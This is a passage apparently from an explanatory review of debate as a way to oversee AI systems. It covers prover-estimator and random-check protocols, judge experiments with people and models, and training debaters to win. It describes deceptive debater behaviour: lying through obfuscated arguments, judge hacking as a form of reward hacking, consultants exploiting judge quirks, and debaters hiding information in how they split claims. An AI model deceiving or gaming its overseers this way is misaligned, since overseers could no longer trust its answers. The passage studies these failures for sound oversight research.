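| Payment for Alice's answer | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Alice's average total** | **0.44** | **0.58** | **0.58** |

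In the last column, Bob claims a 60% chance that exactly two results are wrong, with each pair equally likely. This is the least doubt he can cast on each result while giving the whole claim a 40% chance of being true. He still loses more than he would by being honest, because the consistency check exposes him if he changes his story and the judge exposes him if he doesn't.

Now suppose that Alice gives a false answer and defends it with an obfuscated argument. The argument needs all four of its parts to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the answer is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%, and Alice gets no reward for it. He then says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every part a probability of 75% and still implies 0% for the whole, so the consistency check gives no reward either.

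Alice now has to pick a part and say which way Bob is wrong. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Either way, she earns nothing on average. An honest "no" would have earned her 0.44, so Bob has made the lie unprofitable without finding the flaw.

### An honest argument that fails

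The same tactic works against some true arguments. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with four steps, all of which must be true. Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 75%, as before. Alice picks any step and says 75% is too low, the judge agrees, and she earns 0.25. She would have earned 0.44 if Bob had been honest, so he does better by lying. With 1,000 steps, Bob could give each step 99.9%, and Alice would earn only 0.001, almost the same as a liar would.

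Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors in its parts can't change its conclusion much. Suppose each part's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors occur in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ times ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | ρ |
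|---|---|
| At least two of three lab results must be correct, and all three are | 1.5 |
| Most of 99 papers must support a claim, and 66 do | about 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers must support a claim, and 50 do | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof must be correct, and they are | 1,000 |

Developers could set ρ higher to allow more fragile arguments. With ρ = 4, Bob can no longer gain by lying about the four-step proof, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward falls from 0.44 to 0.06. With ρ = 1,000, it would be one millionth, which is probably too small to influence training.

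Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol, reports a proof that such an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent and not, for example, five newspaper reports copied from one press release. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

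Mathematical proofs usually don't meet the conditions that prover-estimator debate requires, so the revised paper suggests having software check the mathematical parts of an argument and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

### What the proof guarantees

The theorem gives separate guarantees for true and false answers. If Alice can answer every question she raises and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she often answers wrongly, Bob can keep her average earnings below this level, even when her arguments are unstable. An unstable argument can therefore make the protocol reject a true answer, but it doesn't make lying profitable.

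This holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with individual lies. Developers could at least tell whether training had worked by comparing her average payoff with the level it should reach under the theorem.

Bob's task can take a lot of computation because he has to consider every combination of true and false parts. The proof's upper bound on his work includes a factor of eight for each part, which comes to about a billion for ten parts. The protocol is therefore meant for splitting a claim into a few parts at a time.

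The proof also doesn't show how to build Bob, only that a good enough Bob of limited size exists. It starts with rough estimates and corrects them until Alice has no method of telling them from the true answers. But each correction requires knowing the true answers, and if developers knew those, they wouldn't need the debate. They would have to find Bob through training instead.

The guarantee also assumes that Bob plays well against Alice's current strategy, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

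### Reservations about the 2025 protocol

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change how serious people consider the problem of obfuscated arguments to be. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. It still rejects honest arguments that are long and fragile, and avoiding that had always been the hard part.

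She hoped for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians often can in a proof. If so, Bob's failure to find a flaw would be good evidence for the argument, but prover-estimator debate doesn't use that evidence.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if the judge had a systematic bias, such as believing claims that sound positive. Alice writes the parts and chooses which one the judge sees. If Bob gives an accurate probability for a positive-sounding falsehood, the judge will disagree with him. If he predicts the judge's mistake instead, his probabilities may be inconsistent with one another. Steiner thought Alice would profit in both cases.

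Irving agreed this was a serious problem, but pointed out it isn't specific to debate. A biased judge could reach the wrong answer even after examining every part of an argument. He was especially worried about using such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

A third commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the four-part example, she would pick the false part, say 75% was too high, and earn 0.75 instead of nothing. Irving replied that the proof, like cross-examination, assumes both debaters have the same knowledge. He didn't expect the guarantee to hold if Alice was much stronger or a very different kind of model.

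### Checking parts at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those parts. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, and Alice has to split and defend that part in the same way. This repeats until a part is small enough for the judge to decide whether it is true.

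Bob can work out how often to check each part without knowing which part is false or how likely each one is to be false. He gives every part a weight, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum is the argument's sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it equals ρ.

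Suppose Alice claims that a will is valid because the signature is genuine and at least two of three witnesses are reliable. She says that the signature and all three witnesses are good. A forged signature alone would overturn her conclusion, so the signature gets a weight of 1. Two witnesses would have to be unreliable to overturn it, so each witness gets a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, so Bob checks the signature with probability 1/2.5, or 40%, and each witness with probability 20%. If the will is invalid, he has at least a 40% chance of picking something false.

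After d splits, Bob's chance of catching a false answer is at least 1 in ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three splits, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions would catch Alice at least 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything instead would mean judging 970,299 small claims.

The calculation assumes the judge is always right. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates, so developers couldn't reject an answer because of a single loss. They would have to compare how often Alice lost with how often the judge made mistakes, which would take many more debates.

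The new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that the number of human judgments can't be reduced much further if those judgments are treated as a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge's procedure can ask for a judgment but can't inspect how people reach it. Even with an honest Bob helping, any such protocol needs a number of judgments that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Checking a proof with 1,000 essential steps therefore takes many judgments under any such protocol, as long as the judgments needed for the different steps are unrelated.

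Some classical results in complexity theory avoid this kind of limit by using the code of the procedure that checks the answer. Nobody has such code for human judgment, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by relying on Bob's own ability to solve the problem or on a weaker assumption about human judgment.

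Similar conditions can make Bob unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi present protocols with a single debater. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong, or if those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity. If an argument is robust enough, some of the protection may therefore come from its structure rather than from an opponent.

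### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

All of these protocols assume that the debaters can already predict the judge's decisions. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study what happens when debaters have to learn to do so from the verdicts. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. They know a set of possible judges but not which one is judging them. After each debate, they see the verdict but never the correct answer.

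Competition can hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters can choose arguments that let them learn the most about the judge from its verdicts, including counterarguments made only to see how the judge responds.

This doesn't mean developers should reward debaters for cooperating. The cooperating debaters in the model both aim for the correct answer, but debate is meant to supervise systems that may not. Two systems rewarded for agreeing can settle on a false story, as Irving and colleagues argued in 2018.

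Lechner and colleagues also found that, in some debate problems, every wrong verdict can cause several wrong answers. If the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce debaters who are wrong much more often, and further training might not help. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a learner who is told the answer after each question can often reduce its error rate to about the rate at which it is told something false. The debate results are worst cases, and the model doesn't predict how common they would be in practice.

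### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and found almost no sign that the models learned it. They presented the paper, *When Debate Fails*, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

The debates used QuALITY's questions about long stories. The prover claimed that a particular answer was correct and split this claim into smaller ones. The estimator, which could read the story, gave each smaller claim a probability. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided whether the claims were true.

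Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round, using the judge's verdicts to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors still varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. It hardly changed its behaviour from the original model's, so there was little sign that it had learned to be honest or to deceive. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. Training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days.

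In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities close to 50%. A consistency check has nothing useful to compare if the smaller claims are irrelevant to the larger ones.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically become learnable through standard training methods. They call the failure structural and not a result of the models' size. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards and couldn't split claims sensibly, which the theory assumes they can do. Guan and Hou acknowledge the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and suggest that larger experiments might be a better test.

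The experiment also used different rules. In the original protocol, Bob loses exactly what Alice gains, but in the experiment the estimator learned directly from the judge's verdicts on individual claims. The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments, so it can't show whether the protocol prevents them. It does show that training may fail long before hidden flaws become the main problem.

### What developers would have to show

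A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate. A protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments is only one part of that safety case.

Developers would also need good human input, because a debate can't correct a mistake in the judge's standards that affects every answer. And they would need what the sketch calls exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that training has tried enough strategies. If Bob has never tried the argument that would expose Alice, her success in training is only weak evidence that she is honest.

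According to the sketch, debate would reward the behaviour developers want if all of these were in place. Developers would still have to show that the trained model behaves that way once it is deployed. The sketch relies on continued training during deployment to show this. It limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings, where no single mistake would be a disaster and there is time to correct the model. A system that could do irreversible harm with one action would need a different argument.

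Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch is still incomplete in many places. They worry, among other things, that debaters might hide information in how they split a claim into parts. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that even a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate conveys to the judge.

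## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but reasons less well?

Suppose a programmer writes a short program to find the largest number in a list. It starts with zero as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger one. A judge reads the code and thinks it works. A critic then tells the judge to try a list that contains only −3 and −5. The program returns zero, which isn't in the list.

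The judge had the whole program from the start, so the critic revealed nothing new. It helped by replacing a hard question (does this program always work?) with an easy one (what does it do with these two numbers?). This is how debate should help a judge who sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well.

In the hidden-story tests, the judge lacked information that one good quote could supply. When the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters, a quote can't make up the difference, so the judge has to gain something from their reasoning. The baseline is also harder to beat, because this judge can try to answer alone, while a judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. A debate may then do harm by talking the judge out of a correct answer.

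Experiments on the skill gap have had mixed results. They all used ordinary models instructed to argue rather than models trained to win debates.

### Nine kinds of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 two-choice questions from each. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, university subjects with and without images, and questions that people often answer with common misconceptions.

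A logic question might state that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, and then ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The judge had all the information needed to answer. Each of the two answers came with a chain of reasoning, and the experimenters made the wrong chain by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy, the easier baseline, but did much less well against the judge answering alone. On the five sets of text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the results depended on which model was judging.

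| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates and that there was no skill gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters. So they rely on the middle two judges and conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Even the one positive result is weak evidence. If debate made no difference for any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result that strong.

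The experimenters also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge didn't use the information. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

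The logic failures are discouraging because the honest debater had often done its job and still lost.

Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Letting debaters choose the best of four drafts made them more persuasive but didn't clearly improve judge accuracy. Stronger debaters raised accuracy slightly when the judge couldn't see the article, but made less difference when the judge could.

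### When the debater chooses its answer

In ordinary use, an AI system usually gives its own best answer, not an assigned one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy and open debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it chose. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time.

Accuracy alone can be misleading here. A judge who agrees with everything would be right 84% of the time but would approve every mistake. A judge who rejects half of the wrong answers and accepts 85% of the correct ones would be less accurate, at 79%.

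Judges accepted correct answers somewhat more often in open consultancy, but were much better at rejecting wrong answers in open debate. Someone who only wants an answer might prefer consultancy, but a developer who uses the verdicts as a training reward has more reason to prefer debate, because every wrong answer the judge accepts trains the model to repeat it.

### A critic who is free to agree

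*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this use of the verdict. A proposer wrote a solution to a problem, and a critic, played by the same model, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. Nobody had to argue for an answer they believed was wrong.

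The main experiments in the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Software could check every solution, so the experimenters always knew whether the judge was right. They added competition mathematics to the post in June 2026.

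They scored judges by macro-F1, a measure that penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. Suppose a proposer writes ten solutions, and seven are correct. One judge accepts all ten, while another accepts five of the seven correct solutions and rejects two of the three wrong ones. Both judges are right about seven solutions, but the second has a higher macro-F1.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the judge's verdicts of "correct" and one for its verdicts of "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2R / (2R + M), where R is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, and M is the number of times it gave the verdict wrongly or failed to give it when it should have.

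| | Accepts everything | Rejects some |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for "correct" | 14 / (14 + 3) = 0.82 | 10 / (10 + 3) = 0.77 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.41** | **0.67** |

The first judge gets no credit for wrong solutions, because it never found one.

### Where the critic helped

The next table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. In the "solution only" column, the judge saw the proposer's solution but no arguments.

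| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
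| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

On the puzzles and programming problems, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen models, a simpler prompt for the judge raised the consultancy score and reduced debate's lead to 7.3 points.

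The experimenters also count two of the three mathematics pairings as successes for debate, but that count depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, yet it did just as well when it saw only the solution. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled this judge in consultancy, and the critic in debate only corrected the error. The smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, did worse on mathematics with a full debate than with no arguments.

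Debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and programming, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not reject many more correct ones. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps, but the difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't predict it. Debate helped the Qwen debater's judge a great deal and didn't help the gpt-oss debater's judge, although the difference in ability was almost the same in both pairs. Working alone, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 points more.

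Success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic's own verdicts were clearly more accurate than those of a judge who saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally accurate, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. The experimenters reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and noted whether it had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

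These two conditions either both held or both failed in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis, not an established law. It is still useful to developers, who could measure both on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

### Is it still a debate?

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic decided which side to take by reasoning about the solution, and both debaters could read that reasoning. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that "this doesn't sound like adversarial debate, it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading system with extra steps. The commenter argued that research on supervising untrustworthy systems should test debaters who are really trying to beat each other.

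The experimenters agreed that their format wasn't adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy. They plan to train models both in this format and in a zero-sum one. In the planned cooperative version, debaters get no reward for agreeing, and both lose points if they agree on a wrong answer. This avoids the problem that Irving and colleagues saw in rewarding agreement, but the penalty requires someone to find out that the shared answer is wrong.

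The objection matters because the judges may have been trusting the critic more than checking it. In the successful pairings on puzzles and programming, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, which is roughly how often it recognised the right verdict, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are also hard for the judge. But the experimenters write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping".

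A judge who copies the critic does well as long as the critic is honest, and in this experiment the critic had no incentive to lie. If a developer trained the critic to win, the same judge would presumably copy its lies too.

The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The one that accepts 50% of the solutions scores 0.50, and the one that accepts 90% scores 0.40. Consultancy makes judges agree more, so it could score worse for this reason alone.

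The experimenters replied that this effect was too small to explain their results. For the larger Qwen models on programming problems, random judges who accepted solutions as often as the real judges did would have differed by about one point, whereas the actual difference was 14. They also published plain accuracy, which debate improved by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles for both pairings and by 7.6 on programming for the larger Qwen models. On mathematics, the two gains were only 2.5 and 5 points.

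Another commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its critic, or a closely related one. The judge and critic might therefore understand each other unusually well, or share the same blind spots. The experimenters thought shared blind spots were more likely, in which case a judge from another company might benefit more.

### People with mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested people and AI models on the same debates. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft, with ten questions on each.

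In one example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one is that the government supported research into such flights and lost interest after concluding they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Unlike logic puzzles, these questions need little reasoning, but the judge may not know the facts. No source is hidden, and no software verifies what the debaters say. The honest debater can mention that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, but a judge who has never heard of Concorde has to take the debater's word for it.

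The experimenters analysed responses from 507 people across five conditions. Before reading anything, participants said whether they believed a general claim about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. About half were wrong. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
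|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it looks larger than it is because participants in the debate condition began below 50%. Even people who tossed a coin the second time would have improved on average. The 57.6% accuracy after debate also isn't clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would produce at least as many correct answers about 9% of the time.

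The individual changes are better evidence. Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 moved to the correct one. If they had switched without regard to the truth, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the correct answer, because more people had started with the wrong answer than with the right one.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

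Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question too. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

### The split among AI judges

The AI judges started with much more knowledge than the people. The table shows how the AI judges did when the experimenters gave them no beliefs to adopt.

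| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after the debates wasn't significant at the usual 5% level, but a similar decline after consultancy was (p = 0.041). Gemma 3 4B, by far the smallest model in the table, scored below chance after the debates. Two other small models also got worse, but not significantly.

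The facts were probably in these models' training data, so a strong judge had little to learn from a debate and could still be talked out of a correct belief. To create something closer to human misconceptions, the experimenters told half of the judges to adopt the true general belief and the other half the false one. This lowered accuracy before the debates to about 50%. Debate raised it by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, and made no significant difference for the other three large models.

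It is hard to say what this measures, because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A judge that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see the truth.

### Do several judges do better?

The same experiment tested panels. For the human panels, the experimenters later put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

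Most of this gain probably came from reading the debate, not from voting. In a largely overlapping sample, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. They were more accurate when they put their confidence at 85 or higher, at 75%, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

Other participants discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four. Discussion did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% right before it and 62.2% after. In another version, each participant talked to two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

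The experimenters again assigned beliefs in the AI panels, giving the false belief a majority of one in half of them. Some panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing three copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without forced agreement, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one only 18% of the time. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help significantly.

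Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. But the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show that mixing models caused the improvement.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the judge had to do | Could the critic agree? | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, AI judges | Answer questions in logic, mathematics and science | No | Judge answers alone | Small benefit, none or harm |
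| May 2026, AI judges | Check a program or puzzle solution | Yes | Proposer defends its solution alone | Large benefit in three of five pairings |
| October 2026, people | Choose between unfamiliar factual claims | No | Same person before the debate | Improvement |
| October 2026, AI judges | The same | No | Same model before the debate | One significant improvement among five large models |

The critic's freedom to agree may explain much of the difference between the 2024 and May 2026 results. When the experimenters assign the sides, somebody objects to every correct answer, so the objection alone is no evidence of a mistake. A critic's own choice of side does provide evidence. Suppose 74% of solutions are correct and the critic recognises both correct and wrong ones 85% of the time. If the critic disagrees, the chance that the solution is wrong rises from 26% to 67%. If it agrees, the chance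 that the solution is correct rises from 74% to 94%. A judge could learn this much without reading any arguments, which may be why later rebuttals added so little.

The tasks also differ in how easily one objection can settle them. A program that fails on one input is wrong, and a judge can trace the program on that input step by step. A judge has no such test for an ambiguous question about a common misconception, or for a claim about aviation policy when they can't look anything up.

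The judge's ability also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which copied Kenton and colleagues' format for the questions about misconceptions, found that judges with greater general capability did better. But a very capable judge may not need the debate, and a very weak one may not be able to use it. The October experimenters suspect that debate works best for judges between these extremes. Their human results fit this only if the human judges were closer to the debaters in ability than the small models were, which nobody measured directly.

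Newer models may simply be better judges. In 2024, asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict usually made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weak judges replaced the debaters' good reasoning with their own worse reasoning, and suspected that developers train models to answer questions rather than judge debates. By 2026, only the judges that did their own checking benefited.

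In all of these debates, the debaters largely choose the form of their arguments. The prime-counting game forces debaters to narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check, but these debates have no such rule. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of such debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests another reason for weak results. In its analysis, the advantage of debate depends on how much the two debaters' knowledge differs, measured by comparing their internal representations. In the main experiments here, both debaters were the same model. But the proposer and critic on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were also the same model, and debate still improved the judge's score by 14 points or more, so a critic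 can help a weaker judge without knowing anything the proposer doesn't. Pairing different models would also break the assumption of equal knowledge that cross-examination and prover-estimator debate rely on.

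## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

A model trained on the judge's verdicts tries many thousands of arguments, while a model that is only told to argue uses the first ones it generates. Each training step makes the winning arguments more likely. If some kind of false argument reliably persuades the judge, training will probably find and reinforce it, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

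Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict, so the main danger is judge hacking. We can't detect it from the reward alone. Suppose a proposer solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Training could then go in two directions.

| | Before training | The proposer learns to fool the judge | The proposer learns to solve every problem |
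|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 | – |
| Reward | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Proposer accuracy | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 66% | 90% |

A developer who sees only the reward can't tell the last two columns apart, so the experiments described here use questions with known answers. This lets the experimenters measure what training has done.

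Proposer accuracy, which matters most when developers use debate only for training, can rise while judge accuracy falls.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to debate questions from QuALITY about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments. Training reinforced the argument for the answer the judge picked and discouraged the other. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

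On 500 new questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers stayed at about 67%. Each of these figures averages over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement came from the judge's training. The debaters became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

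Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training the debaters themselves made the judge more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same kind of questions. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had been trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments and was not updated while the debaters trained. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same answer. The experimenters continued the debate from each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that answer at the end.

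The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this stage of training to 67% after it, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate when judging them. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant apparently quoted less than before, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

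The researchers then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants had probably learned to exploit peculiarities of the judge they trained against.

To see what an opponent contributes, the researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy.

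| What the judge received | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77% |
| A case for each answer, read together, with neither side having seen the other's | 75% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| A case for one answer only | 68% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows came from the judge hearing a case for both answers, without either side replying to the other. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that rebuttals had little effect on the judge. Debate training may have helped mainly by teaching the models to bring better evidence, which matters less when the judge can already see everything.

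Neither study measured proposer accuracy, because the experimenters assigned the answers.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

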